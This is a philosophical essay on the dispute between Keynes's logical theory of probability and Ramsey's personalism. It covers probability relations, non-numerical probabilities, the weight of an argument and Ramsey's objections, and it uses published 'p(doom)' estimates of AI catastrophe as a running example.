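# The Keynes–Ramsey dispute over probability and the displacement of the logical view by personalism

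## Two ways to read the probability of a one-off event

John Maynard Keynes and Frank Ramsey disagreed about what people assert when they call something probable. Keynes, best known as an economist, held that probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, so the evidence determines how strongly anyone who has it should believe the conclusion. Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, replied that nobody perceives any such relation. He treated a probability as one person's degree of belief, which has to be consistent with that person's other degrees of belief. Philosophers now call Keynes's position the logical view and the position that grew out of Ramsey's personalism. Personalism displaced the logical view, which became a minority position. The dispute has practical interest again because artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and executives publish percentages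 for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and people often argue over those percentages as if the evidence determined them.

Keynes submitted a dissertation on probability to King's College, Cambridge, in March 1908, hoping for a fellowship. He failed, but won one a year later with a revised version. His wartime work at the Treasury delayed the book, *A Treatise on Probability*, until 1921. Its first chapter, *The Meaning of Probability* (1921), sets out the core of his position. Ramsey, an eighteen-year-old undergraduate, attacked the book in January 1922 in a short magazine review, *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922). He set out his own theory in the essay "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926 but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), did not publish. He died on 19 January 1930, aged twenty-six, and his friend Richard Braithwaite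 published the essay in a collection in 1931. Keynes responded to the collection that year and made some concessions, though scholars disagree about how much he conceded. In Italy, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a theory close to Ramsey's in papers of the 1930s. In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage published a book that derived personal probabilities from axioms about rational preference.

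### A report on the evidence, or on the speaker

The sentence "on this evidence the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent" can be read in two ways. It can describe the evidence, meaning that the available experiments, incidents and arguments support the conclusion to a certain degree, regardless of who assesses them. It can also describe the speaker, meaning that she is about as confident of a catastrophe as she would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists both among the three main concepts of probability. The third is physical probability, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying this year, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it.

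In ordinary talk we rarely need to ask whether a probability describes the evidence or the speaker's confidence, because a sensible person tries to be as confident as her evidence warrants. But suppose the speaker is sincere but has given one argument far too much weight, and the evidence supports a catastrophe only to a degree of 2 per cent. Her sentence is then false as a report on the evidence but true as a report on her own confidence, which she could misreport only by lying or by misjudging her own mind. Suppose also that a colleague with the same evidence says 40 per cent. If both are describing the evidence, they contradict each other and at least one of them is mistaken, whereas if each is describing their own confidence, there is no contradiction and both can be right.

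The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case in which the two readings give different answers. Everyone might be irrationally certain of a hypothesis even though the present evidence counts strongly against it. Confidence in the hypothesis would then be total, but its probability on the evidence would be low. A personalist need not accept that description. She can say that, given that evidence, she would be much less confident than these people are, and that this is all "the evidence counts against it" means. Keynes and Ramsey disagreed about whether the phrase means anything more.

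### The terms and their arithmetic

A *proposition* is something that is either true or false, such as "the die shows 1", which has a probability of 1/6 for a fair die. "AI doom" becomes a proposition only when somebody specifies what would count as doom and by when. Keynes considered the usual talk of "events" and their "happening" vague, so he assigned probabilities to propositions instead.

*Evidence*, for present purposes, consists of the propositions that a person takes as known. If somebody glimpses the die and reports an odd number, the probability of a 1 rises to 1/3; had the report been of an even number, it would have fallen to 0. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one proposition given another, and the usual definition makes it a ratio:

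P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

For the die, that is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The 10-per-cent sentence has the same form, since it begins "on this evidence". Keynes held that every probability is of this kind, and that calling a proposition probable means nothing unless we specify the knowledge it is relative to.

*Odds* express a probability as the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, which a bookmaker would quote as 9 to 1 against.

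A *degree of belief*, or credence, is how strongly a person believes a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who believes to degree 0.1 that it will rain would consider 10 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it does. Ramsey's method of measuring belief relies on choices roughly like this one. When probabilities have numbers, both camps accept the same laws for them: they lie between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and the probabilities of incompatible alternatives add up, so a fair die shows 1 or 2 with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

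*Bayes' rule* turns a conditional probability round. An art buyer may know how often a certain pigment turns up in forgeries and want to know how likely a painting with that pigment is to be forged. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

It follows from the ratio above, because P(H and E) equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H). Suppose 10 per cent of a dealer's paintings are forgeries, and the pigment occurs in 80 per cent of his forgeries and 20 per cent of his genuine works. The pigment then occurs in 26 per cent of his stock (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26), and the probability of forgery given the pigment is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 per cent. The calculation is quicker in odds. The pigment is four times as common among forgeries as among genuine works, so the 1 to 9 odds of forgery become 4 to 9.

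P(H), the buyer's figure before the pigment test, is the *prior probability*. A second buyer, who distrusts the dealer and starts from 50 per cent, ends at 80 per cent. Both buyers have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same test result, yet their final figures differ by 49 percentage points. Here the dealer's records could settle which starting figure is right. Where no records exist, neither Bayes' rule nor the other laws of probability can supply a starting figure, because they only derive new probabilities from existing ones. On the logical view, the buyers' shared background evidence still fixes the starting figure, while personalism leaves it to each buyer.

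### What "p(doom)" names

People in AI call the percentage in the example sentence a p(doom), a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Giving a number is useful because people can mean very different probabilities by a word like "optimist". *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer by the volunteer-supported site AISafety.info, recounts that when an interviewer asked Lina Khan for hers while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist and then put it at about 15 per cent, whereas another optimist might have meant less than 1 per cent.

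People who state a p(doom) mean different things by "doom". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *What is "p(doom)"?* adds that some count only disasters before a date such as 2040, and that some leave out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI. The more technical-sounding term "existential catastrophe" does not remove the ambiguity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, remarks that it is not completely clear what that notion amounts to.

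A subtler ambiguity is what the probability is conditional on. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a forum post against using the term, points out that it can mean the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200, or the probability that everyone dies shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives, given that it does. Suppose somebody thinks superintelligence is 50 per cent likely this century, puts extinction at 20 per cent if it comes, and sees no other way for AI to end humanity. She can give her p(doom) as 20 per cent or, multiplying by 0.5, as 10 per cent. Her beliefs are the same either way, so we can't tell whether two people agree just by comparing their figures. They need to settle on one proposition, such as "AI will cause human extinction before 2100", before it makes sense to ask whether their numbers describe the evidence or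 their own degrees of belief.

### Why a frequency cannot settle the number

For many probabilities the question hardly arises, because people can count cases. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against p(doom), uses this figure as an example of an accountable probability, because anyone who doubted Graunt could redo the sums. Car insurers similarly price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call the set of cases counted a reference class.

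An event that can happen at most once offers no comparable set of cases. If a probability is just the share of cases in which something happened, even a fair coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who identified probabilities with frequencies in infinitely long series of trials, accepted the consequence and denied that "probability of death" has any meaning for one particular person. Human extinction is an especially awkward single case because it has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it did. Its probability can't be zero merely because it has never happened, since the same reasoning would give every unprecedented disaster a probability of zero the day before it happened.

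*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for policymakers, finds that widening the reference class does not solve the problem. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, among other classes, but the essay finds that none bears on the central uncertainties: whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. It concedes that the choice of class is always partly a matter of intuition, but with car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried different classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. His starting probabilities that AGI would take control of the resources humans now control, a wider outcome than extinction,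 ranged from 5 to 60 per cent depending on the class. He calls the work rough and dependent on subjective judgement calls, and the twelvefold range supports that description.

It is sometimes possible to estimate the probability of an event without precedent. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the odds of one because they have observed thousands of small impacts and have a physical model that relates size to frequency. The policy essay treats asteroids as the exception, and the contrast with AI seems fair because the unknowns about AI concern technology and politics, where no model of that quality exists.

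The fact that a p(doom) is not a frequency does not make it only a feeling, although much of the discussion assumes that it does. Axios reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are just "giving you their gut feeling". *What is "p(doom)"?* is less dismissive but also holds that someone who says 20 per cent is expressing her own uncertainty and might bet at 4 to 1 against. It adds that her number may change with whatever is on her mind, even when she has learned nothing new. If the number describes her confidence, each report can be true when she makes it, but if it describes the evidence, at most one can be right, because the evidence has not changed.

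The Cosmos Institute uses the personal reading to object to p(doom) estimates. It argues that every p(doom) is a subjective probability, that subjective probabilities need only be consistent with one another, and that a claim under no further constraint "can't be wrong about the world". The argument works if personal confidence and observed frequency are the only two options, and the essay considers no others. It leaves out evidential support, though one of its own comparisons appears to depend on it. The essay describes a roomful of cardiologists with the same training and the same scans, some of whom put a patient's risk of heart failure at 0.1 per cent and others at 99 per cent. Anyone would conclude that some of them had gone badly wrong, but that is possible only if the scans support one answer better than another, whatever each doctor feels. A personalist can reply that cardiologists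 have seen thousands of hearts and their estimates can be checked against that record, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. This reply explains how doctors come to agree, but it does not show that evidence stops supporting conclusions to any particular degree when there is no such record, and Keynes thought that it never stops.

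## Keynes's probability relation

If premises prove a conclusion, they do so no matter who reads them. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) extended this idea to evidence that falls short of proof. He argued that when we say Darwin gives good grounds for accepting natural selection, we mean that a connection holds between Darwin's evidence and his theory regardless of our beliefs, not just that we feel inclined to agree. Keynes thought this connection was as real as the one between the premises and conclusion of a syllogism, though of a lower degree.

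Let h be the evidence and a the conclusion. If knowing h justifies believing a to degree α, then on Keynes's definition a probability relation of degree α holds between them, and he writes

a/h = α

Keynes's expression a/h, in which the stroke is not a division sign, corresponds to the modern P(a | h). He could not define it by the usual ratio because he had no unconditional probabilities to start from. He labels the relation's two extremes, certainty and impossibility, 1 and 0. Under one of his axioms, exactly one probability relation holds between any conclusion and any consistent evidence.

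In *Probability and arguments*, Peden (2021) restates the idea in the terms of modern logic, treating probability, like validity, as a feature of an argument. Suppose someone observes many cats in varied circumstances, finds them all kind to birds, and concludes that all cats are. Her observations support the conclusion to the same degree even if, unknown to her, those cats were unusually gentle. Peden also distinguishes the probability relation from rational belief, although the relation should guide belief. Similarly, anyone who wants to believe truths should avoid believing contradictions, but that advice does not define a contradiction.

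### One conclusion, many probabilities

Keynes compared calling a proposition probable with calling a town three miles away. In both cases the speaker expects the listener to supply the starting point, which is a place for the town and a body of evidence for the proposition. The town's distance depends on where it is measured from, and no one distance is the real one.

The philosopher C. D. Broad gave another example in his review of the book for *Mind*, *Critical Notices* (1922). If all you know about a man is that he has just swallowed arsenic, then on that evidence he will very probably be dead within half an hour. If you then learn that he has also taken an emetic, his death is much less probable on the combined evidence. The second probability is no more correct than the first, because it relates the same conclusion to a different body of evidence. The first does not become false if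 the man recovers. Keynes thought it as absurd to deny that an opinion was ever probable, once objections have come to light, as to deny on arriving in a town that it was ever three miles away.

Probable arguments therefore differ from proofs. If p implies q and we know that p is true, we can assert q by itself. But as Broad pointed out, we can never drop the evidence from a statement of probability. Adding a premise also can't make a valid proof invalid, but one more fact can make a strong probable argument weak, as in the emetic example.

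Keynes accepted "the probability" of something as shorthand for its probability given everything the speaker knows. People who know different things can therefore give different probabilities without disagreeing, just as two travellers can truthfully give different distances to the same town. He was willing to call probability subjective to that extent, because our circumstances determine which premises we have, though they do not affect what those premises support.

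### How anyone knows the relation

Keynes calls a proposition primary if it makes no claim about probability and secondary if it asserts a probability relation. When a doctor believes that a man who has taken arsenic will probably die within half an hour, the primary proposition is that he will die within that time. The secondary proposition is that his death is highly probable given that he has taken arsenic. The doctor doesn't know the primary proposition, which may turn out to be false, but she knows the evidence and the secondary proposition, and together they justify her in believing the primary one to a high degree.

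The secondary proposition has to be true. Suppose a man thinks a patient will probably die because a black cat crossed the patient's path. His belief is not rational, even if the patient dies, because the cat's crossing does not make death probable. Rational belief of any degree thus rests on knowledge, and Keynes has to explain how people come to know secondary propositions.

Keynes's answer is direct acquaintance, his term for the contact we have with our own sensations, with the meanings of our words and with the relations between them. Someone who sees yellow and understands the words "yellow" and "colour" can know without argument that yellow is a colour. Keynes held that we perceive logical relations, including probability relations, in a similar way. His theory seems to require some direct perception of this sort, because if the doctor needed an argument for her secondary proposition,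 that argument would rest on a further secondary proposition, which she would also need to know.

Keynes's rules for comparing probabilities reduce most cases, and perhaps all of them, to one simple kind of judgement about whether a new piece of evidence supports or counts against a conclusion. Numbers come only from a separate rule about equally probable alternatives, so people need not perceive numerical values directly. Keynes also admitted that we often pass from evidence to conclusion without being able to say what relation we have perceived, and was "inclined to believe" that such a relation exists whenever the step is legitimate.

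Keynes assumed that we know our ultimate premises for certain. He wrote that his theory would need modification if some arguments started from premises that were themselves only probable. Much of what people ordinarily call evidence, such as a witness's report or a half-remembered measurement, seems to be a premise of that kind.

Keynes held that degrees of probability can be described by the degrees of belief they justify, but that the probability relation itself cannot be analysed into simpler ideas, as "bachelor" can be analysed into "unmarried" and "man". He conceded that he could not prove this, but argued that everyone who had tried to find a definition had failed and that the notion strikes the mind as something new and independent. Neither ground is strong. Past failures may only show that nobody has been clever enough, and the appeal to how the notion strikes the mind will not persuade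 a reader whom, like Ramsey later, it does not strike at all.

As Coates shows in *Keynes, Wittgenstein, and Probability in the Tractatus*, Keynes had absorbed the philosophy that G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell worked out at Cambridge around 1900. They held that relations are as real as the things they relate and exist independently of any mind. They also held that some objects of thought are too simple to define, so people can know them only by intuition. Moore thought that we can define a horse by listing its parts and their arrangement, but that such definitions eventually reach notions that have no parts and so cannot be defined. Russell wanted his readers to become acquainted with the indefinable notions of logic as they were with redness or the taste of a pineapple, and thought there was "nothing to be done" for a reader who could not. Keynes attended Moore's lectures and discussed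 his dissertation with both men. His probability relation is another indefinable, and it raises the same difficulty for readers who cannot intuit it.

A logical theory of probability can do without a mysterious extra relation that people have to perceive. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had known Keynes at Cambridge since 1912, published such a theory in his *Tractatus* in the same year as Keynes's book, and Coates argues that he was partly attacking ideas like Keynes's. Wittgenstein used truth tables, which list every combination of truth and falsity that a set of simple propositions can have. If P is true in seven rows of the table, and Q is also true in three of those seven, then P gives Q a probability of 3/7. The content of the two propositions determines the probability, and every probability has a number. But the method requires us to break every statement down into elementary propositions,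 and Wittgenstein could not say what these were, so his theory never yields a probability for anything that people actually say.

### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes did not think that the α in a/h = α is usually a number. He argued that the prices underwriters at Lloyd's of London quoted for almost any risk were not evidence to the contrary, because a price shows only that the risk is smaller than the price. On 23 August 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60 per cent to insure against Woodrow Wilson's winning the American presidency, 30 per cent against William Taft and 20 per cent against Theodore Roosevelt. Only one of them could win, so a broker who sold equal cover against all three was sure of a profit whatever their chances, since he collected 110 for every 100 he might have to pay out. Keynes found the rates for the *Waratah*, a ship that had vanished off South Africa, more arbitrary still.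 They rose as time passed, fell when search parties sailed, rose when somebody found nameless wreckage, and fell again when people recalled a ship that had drifted helpless for two months and survived. He doubted that there was a rational basis for quoting 75 per cent on one day and 83 on another.

An opponent can accept all this and still say that the numbers exist but are hard to find. W. F. Donkin had argued in 1851 that nobody could work out the energy of motion of all the particles in a human body, though nobody doubts that it has a value. Keynes thought the comparison failed because in most cases nobody has suggested even an impracticable method for calculating the probability. With the particles, we know what we would have to measure and add up. But a degree of probability does not seem to consist of equal parts, and Keynes saw no sign of a common unit for measuring all probabilities.

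Keynes's best example of the difficulty of putting a number on a probability is a court case. The *Daily Express* ran a beauty contest for which some 6,000 women sent in photographs. Readers' votes reduced the field to 50, and Seymour Hicks was to pick 12 winners in person. One finalist, who had come top in her district, did not get a fair opportunity to attend and sued for the loss of her chance. An appeal judge reasoned that with 12 prizes among 50 women the average chance was about one in four, and thought it right to leave the damages to the jury, which had set them at £100. Keynes approved of this as rough justice, but pointed out that winning her district clearly made her chance better than that of a finalist who had not won hers, though nobody could say by how much, and that Hicks's personal taste mattered too. The court could get a number only by ignoring part of the evidence, so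 its number was the probability given the rest.

In the contest, we can at least say that one fact improved the chance. Keynes argued that sometimes we cannot make even this kind of comparison. Suppose you are going for a walk, and the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes held that in some such cases rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. You then cannot decide by reasoning whether to take an umbrella, so it is sensible to choose on a whim and set off.

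The example fits a rule that Keynes gives later in the book. A single independent piece of relevant evidence always makes a conclusion more or less probable, but two pieces that pull in opposite directions may leave it neither more probable, less probable nor equally probable. This differs from a probability of one half. If rain were exactly as likely as not, one more faint sign of rain would make it more likely than not, but the same sign need not do so when the barometer and the clouds can't be weighed against each other.

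Keynes explained how degrees of probability are ordered by analogy with similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather is more like one in blue morocco than one in blue calf, because the leather matches. It is also more like one in red calf than one in blue calf, because the colour matches. But there is no answer to whether the blue morocco or the red calf is the closer match, since one shares the leather and the other the colour. Keynes thought that degrees of probability form ordered series of this kind, and that "greater" means only "nearer to certainty in the same series".

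Keynes drew a diagram to show how the series fit together. A point O stands for impossibility and a point I for certainty, and several paths run from one to the other, sometimes meeting or crossing. One path carries all the numerical probabilities, including a point A. The points U, V, W, X, Y and Z are non-numerical. One probability is greater than another only if you can reach it from the other by moving steadily towards I along a path. You can move this way from V to A, and from V through W to X or Y. X and Y are on separate branches, so neither is greater than the other, and neither can be compared with A. Z, like V, is less than W, X and Y, but Z and V cannot be compared with each other. U cannot be compared with any of the other five non-numerical points. Mathematicians would now call this arrangement a partial order.

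V has no number but is less than A, which has one, so a probability without a number can still have a numerical limit. We often judge that an argument is stronger than one whose probability we can calculate and weaker than another. Keynes warned against inferring that its probability must then have an exact value between theirs. On his version of the logical view, evidence therefore need not give a conclusion a percentage. For example, the evidence about an AI catastrophe might stand in exactly one probability relation to the conclusion, but that relation might have no number and might not even be comparable with an even chance.

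If probabilities are not all numbers, it is not obvious what adding or multiplying them means, so Keynes had to define both operations. For propositions a and b on evidence h, his definitions are

(a and b)/h + (a and not-b)/h = a/h

(a and b)/h = a/(b and h) × b/h

When the values are numbers, these are the ordinary laws of probability. In Keynes's system, however, they define "+" and "×", and two probabilities that fit neither pattern may have no sum or product. With these definitions and a few axioms, he could prove the familiar theorems, for instance that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to certainty, even when neither has a numerical value.

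### Why probability depends on "human powers"

The French mathematician Laplace and his followers held that every conclusion has a probability between 0 and 1, though we often do not know it. Keynes thought this view appealed to people mainly because of a confusion. People say they don't know the probability of dying in a railway accident until they have seen the accident statistics. But the statistics are new evidence, and they give the conclusion a new probability without revealing the old one. Keynes held that a probability can properly be called unknown only when we have the evidence but lack the skill to see what it supports. He agreed that this happens, since people can fail to estimate a probability through stupidity, or estimate it wrongly.

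Keynes had to limit this admission. To take an example that is not his, suppose that a conjecture in arithmetic follows from the axioms, but only by a proof too long for any human being to take in. A perfect reasoner would see that the axioms make the conjecture certain. If "the probability" means what a perfect reasoner would see, then the conjecture's probability is 1, and no mathematician can ever know this or be guided by it. The same might be true of any argument, because we can't rule out logical relations beyond our grasp, and we would then be, in Keynes's phrase, "altogether adrift in the unknown".

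Keynes therefore made probability "relative to human powers". On his view, the degree of belief that is rational for us is the one our minds' own logical processes lead to, given the secondary propositions we in fact know, even if a better mind is conceivable. He wanted probability to remain a usable guide for creatures with limited insight, but he held that what we should conclude is still an objective matter, given our premises and the kinds of logical relation we can perceive.

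The passage leaves it unclear whose powers count. In an earlier chapter Keynes had said that some people obviously have more logical intuition than others, and that some probability relations may be beyond the powers of "some or all of us". If the individual's powers set the standard, two people with identical evidence could rationally hold different degrees of belief because one has more logical intuition, which would weaken the claim that the evidence alone fixes what to believe. If the powers of human beings in general set the standard, the less gifted of the two may be in the position Keynes wanted to spare everyone. He also gave no test to distinguish stupidity, which leads to mistakes about a probability, from the limits of our powers, which help to determine what the probability is. Ramsey later criticized this passage.

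### The weight of an argument

We usually prefer to act on the probability that takes the emetic into account, although the one that ignores it is just as correct. To discuss this preference, Keynes introduced a second measure, the weight of an argument, which is the amount of relevant evidence behind it. Speaking loosely, he said that probability measures the difference between the favourable and the unfavourable evidence, while weight measures their sum. New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight.

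New evidence can also add weight without changing the probability. Keynes illustrates this with an urn of black and white balls, and the arithmetic is easy in a version with only two balls. At first you know only that each ball, independently of the other, is as likely to be black as white, so the probability of drawing a white one is 1/2. Then somebody looks inside and tells you that there is one of each. The probability is still 1/2, but it is now based on more evidence.

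The difference appears when you draw a white ball and put it back. If you know that the urn holds one of each, the probability that the next ball is white remains 1/2. If you do not, the white ball is evidence about the contents. The urn is now equally likely to hold two white balls or one of each, so the probability that the next ball is white rises to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Keynes remarked that in problems of this sort, the more we already know, the less each new item is likely to change our opinion.

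Keynes distinguished the weight of an argument from its reliability. He insisted that an argument of greater weight is not "more likely to be right", because each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Extra weight does not always reduce the margin of error either. For example, a quantity may most probably be 5 but possibly 6, 7, 8 or 9. New evidence that rules out 6 and 7 adds weight to the argument, yet the remaining possibilities may be more widely scattered around 5 than before.

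Keynes was unsure how much the weight of an argument mattered. He thought it plausible that we should consider weight as well as probability when we act, and that we should gather more evidence when we can, but he found no principle for deciding when to stop looking. Broad wished that Keynes had explained why it is rational to prefer the weightier argument, and suggested a reason himself. According to Broad, we assume that every event has some complete set of conditions that would make it either certain to happen or certain not to. When our evidence is scanty, the conditions we have missed may point strongly the other way. If the probability stays high as the evidence approaches completeness, that is a sign that the complete set would make the event certain. This explains the preference only for someone who shares the assumption, which would be false of an event that is partly a matter of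 chance.

### Broad's verdict

Broad was hardly a neutral reviewer of Keynes's book, having gone over the proofs with Keynes and Russell in the summer of 1914. Russell called it "an amazingly good book" at the time, in a letter that Coates quotes. Broad said he substantially agreed with Keynes and that his generation was unlikely to see a better work on probability. He accepted that probability is a relation between propositions and that some probabilities are non-numerical. He noted that this second claim was much more radical than the common view that every probability has a number, though one that may be hard to discover.

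Broad's complaints were mostly about the later, more technical parts of Keynes's book. He thought Keynes had made an algebraic slip in arguing against the frequency theory, though not one that damaged the general criticism, and he could not see what the elaborate logical apparatus of the second part achieved that plainer language would not. He was more troubled by induction, the step from observed cases to a general law. He agreed with Keynes that this step needs an assumption that nature is built from a limited number of basic properties, and that the assumption must have some probability above zero before experience can confirm it. But the assumption is not self-evident, and the only explanation Broad could offer was that we somehow see directly that it has such a probability. He wrote that how we could see this was "at present wrapped in mystery".

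Broad had no similar worry about perceiving probability relations in general. He wrote that judgements about which evidence is relevant rest on direct insight, just as judgements about the validity of a proof do. Ramsey rejected that comparison.

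## Ramsey's objection that nobody perceives probability relations

Broad thought that people see which way evidence points much as they see that a proof is valid. Ramsey reported that he looked for this kind of insight in himself and didn't find it. He knew Keynes's theory well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attended Keynes's economics lectures as an undergraduate and discussed the *Treatise* with him. He criticised the theory in a magazine review in 1922 and again four years later in the second section of "Truth and Probability". The essay contains five arguments against the probability relation. The most famous is probably not the best, and his review already contained material for a reply to it.

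### What disagreement shows

The best-known argument starts from Ramsey's own experience.

1. Ramsey does not perceive probability relations.
2. If other people perceived them, they would largely agree about which relation holds between two given propositions.
3. They agree very little.
4. So other people probably do not perceive them either, and anyone who wants to show that the relations exist will have to do so by argument.

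The first premise would prove little on its own. A colour-blind man sees no difference between a red card and a green one, but he would be wrong to infer that nobody does. He can test this by asking several people separately to sort a shuffled pack into red and green. If their piles match, he has good reason to believe in a difference he can't see. Ramsey in effect applied the same test to probability relations and thought that people failed it.

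Whether people fail to perceive probability relations depends on what we ask them. They often readily agree on which of two probabilities is greater, and Keynes gave several examples. When a thunderstorm breaks over two people on a walk, both will say that they are less likely to get home alive than before, though neither could say by how much. A painter's characteristic marks on a picture make it more probable that he painted it. Three experiments that vary the incidental conditions support a generalisation better than two do.

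People also agree on some exact numbers. Most will put the probability of drawing white from Keynes's urn at 1/2 if they know it holds one ball of each colour. *Resurrecting Logical Probability* (Franklin 2001), a defence of the logical view, gives an example where the split is uneven. If we know only that Tex is a Texan and that 90 per cent of Texans are rich, the probability that Tex is rich is 0.9.

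People disagree about the probabilities that Keynes thought nobody could calculate or compare, as he would have expected. The historian Edward Gibbon worked out his prospects of life from mortality tables. Keynes remarked that if a doctor had then examined Gibbon, those prospects would have become better or worse, but nobody could have calculated them any longer. Keynes also imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set is the largest, the second varies the irrelevant conditions most carefully, and the third supports the most sweeping generalisation. He thought the question of which generalisation is most probable has no answer. People who have to rank the generalisations anyway, or put a number on Gibbon's chances after the doctor's visit, will naturally give different answers. Much of the disagreement Ramsey had in mind may therefore concern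 questions that, according to Keynes, have no answer.

None of this proves that the relations exist. The two walkers may agree only because both have heard of people killed by lightning, so that each becomes less confident. The case of Tex is harder to explain this way. Franklin argues that personalists have no reason to choose 0.9, because someone who is only 0.2 confident that Tex is rich can still be coherent. Yet nearly everyone would say 0.9 and would think that the person who said 0.2 had made a mistake. A relation between the evidence and the conclusion would explain both facts. A personalist can attribute the agreement to a habit of expectation that most people share, but then people who call 0.2 a mistake seem only to be expressing surprise at someone with a different habit.

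This is the kind of argument Ramsey asked for, since it doesn't require him to perceive anything. Franklin recommends the logical view partly as an explanation of the reasonable level of agreement among scientists, juries and actuaries in straightforward cases. Keynes could not have relied on the argument so easily. He thought that every argument rests on a directly perceived relation, and concluded that logic "can never be made purely mechanical". The inference from people's agreement to the existence of probability relations is itself only probable, so on Keynes's account Ramsey would have to perceive a probability relation before the inference could rationally persuade him that there were any. Defenders can avoid this circle by keeping the relation and giving up direct perception, but that departs considerably from the *Treatise*.

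Franklin suggests that many of the remaining disagreements arise because people bring different background information to a question, and so need not be contradicting one another. He also points out that disagreement alone does not show that a subject has no truths. Moral opinions vary between cultures, but even philosophers who conclude from this that morality is not objective admit that the conclusion needs much more argument. Mathematicians weigh numerical evidence for and against unproved conjectures, and nobody infers that mathematics is a matter of opinion. Franklin is answering an objection about prior probabilities, but his reply applies equally to Ramsey's argument.

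The comparison with mathematics is too favourable to the logical view. A proof can settle a dispute about a conjecture, but two people who disagree about how strongly the same evidence supports a conclusion usually have nothing like a proof to settle it. Ethics is a closer parallel, and a reader who already doubts that there are moral truths will be willing to doubt probability relations too. Ramsey claimed only to "suspect" that other people could not perceive these relations either. Their disagreement supports that suspicion a little, but we would also expect them to disagree if the relations existed and were hard to perceive.

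### Laws without instances

Ramsey next turned to what people do claim to know about probability relations.

1. People claim to know general laws, such as those for adding and multiplying probabilities.
2. They can identify hardly any particular probability relation.
3. It is hard to see how anyone could have so much general knowledge of the relations and know so few instances.

Ramsey compared this to a situation in which everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether a given object was round or square. If we met such people, we would suspect that their "geometry" was about something other than shapes.

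The urn and the Texan count against the second premise, and many similar cases are easy to invent. Keynes could also deny that the laws are a body of observed facts about the relations. His system defines the sum of (a and b)/h and (a and not-b)/h as a/h, so in that system the addition law, like "bachelors are unmarried", follows from a definition rather than from observation.

Ramsey had found a gap in this defence in 1922. The definition works only if equal parts always make equal wholes. Suppose a man's probability of falling ill and dying this year equals a certain ship's probability of meeting a storm and sinking. Suppose also his probability of dying without falling ill equals the ship's probability of sinking without meeting a storm. His probability of dying must then equal the ship's probability of sinking. Nobody would dispute this, but it is a substantive claim about two unrelated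 subjects, and Keynes's definition assumed it without stating it. Ramsey called this a minor flaw, and Keynes could have fixed it by adding an axiom. He would then have had to explain how we know the axiom is true, which is the kind of general knowledge that puzzled Ramsey in the essay. Ramsey thought his own theory could explain why the laws hold by deriving them from the consistency of a person's beliefs.

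### The simplest pairs and the coin

Ramsey's third argument concerns which particular cases people agree about.

1. If probability is a logical relation between propositions, it should be easiest to see between the simplest ones.
2. Nobody claims to be sure what the relation is between "This is red" and "That is blue", or between "This is red" and "That is red".
3. Everybody agrees that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of coming down heads, but nobody can say exactly what evidence this probability is relative to.
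4. So people are confident where a logical relation ought to be hard to see, and at a loss where it ought to be easy.

Those who defend Keynes on the coin example try to state the missing evidence. Brady (2023), in *An Examination of Ramsey's Critique*, says that Ramsey should have written "a fair coin", because the word "fair" contains the evidence. This doesn't help much, because if "fair" means that heads and tails are equally probable, the evidence merely repeats the conclusion. Brady adds that the probability of heads is not 1/2 for an unfair coin. On a theory like Keynes's it may be, because someone who knows that a coin is bent, but has no idea which way, has no more reason to expect heads than tails.

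Franklin states the evidence without using the word. One version is that the coin appears symmetrical. Another adds that about 500 of 1,000 throws with it have come up heads. The probability of heads is 1/2 on either version, though the longer one has more of what Keynes called weight. Ramsey could still object that both leave out many relevant facts: coins hardly ever land on their edges, the thrower isn't a conjuror, and the design on a coin's face doesn't affect how it falls. Most of us have picked up such things without noticing, and we could not list them all. Ramsey seems to be right about the coin, but he said the agreed cases are *always* immensely complicated, and the evidence about Tex fits into one short sentence.

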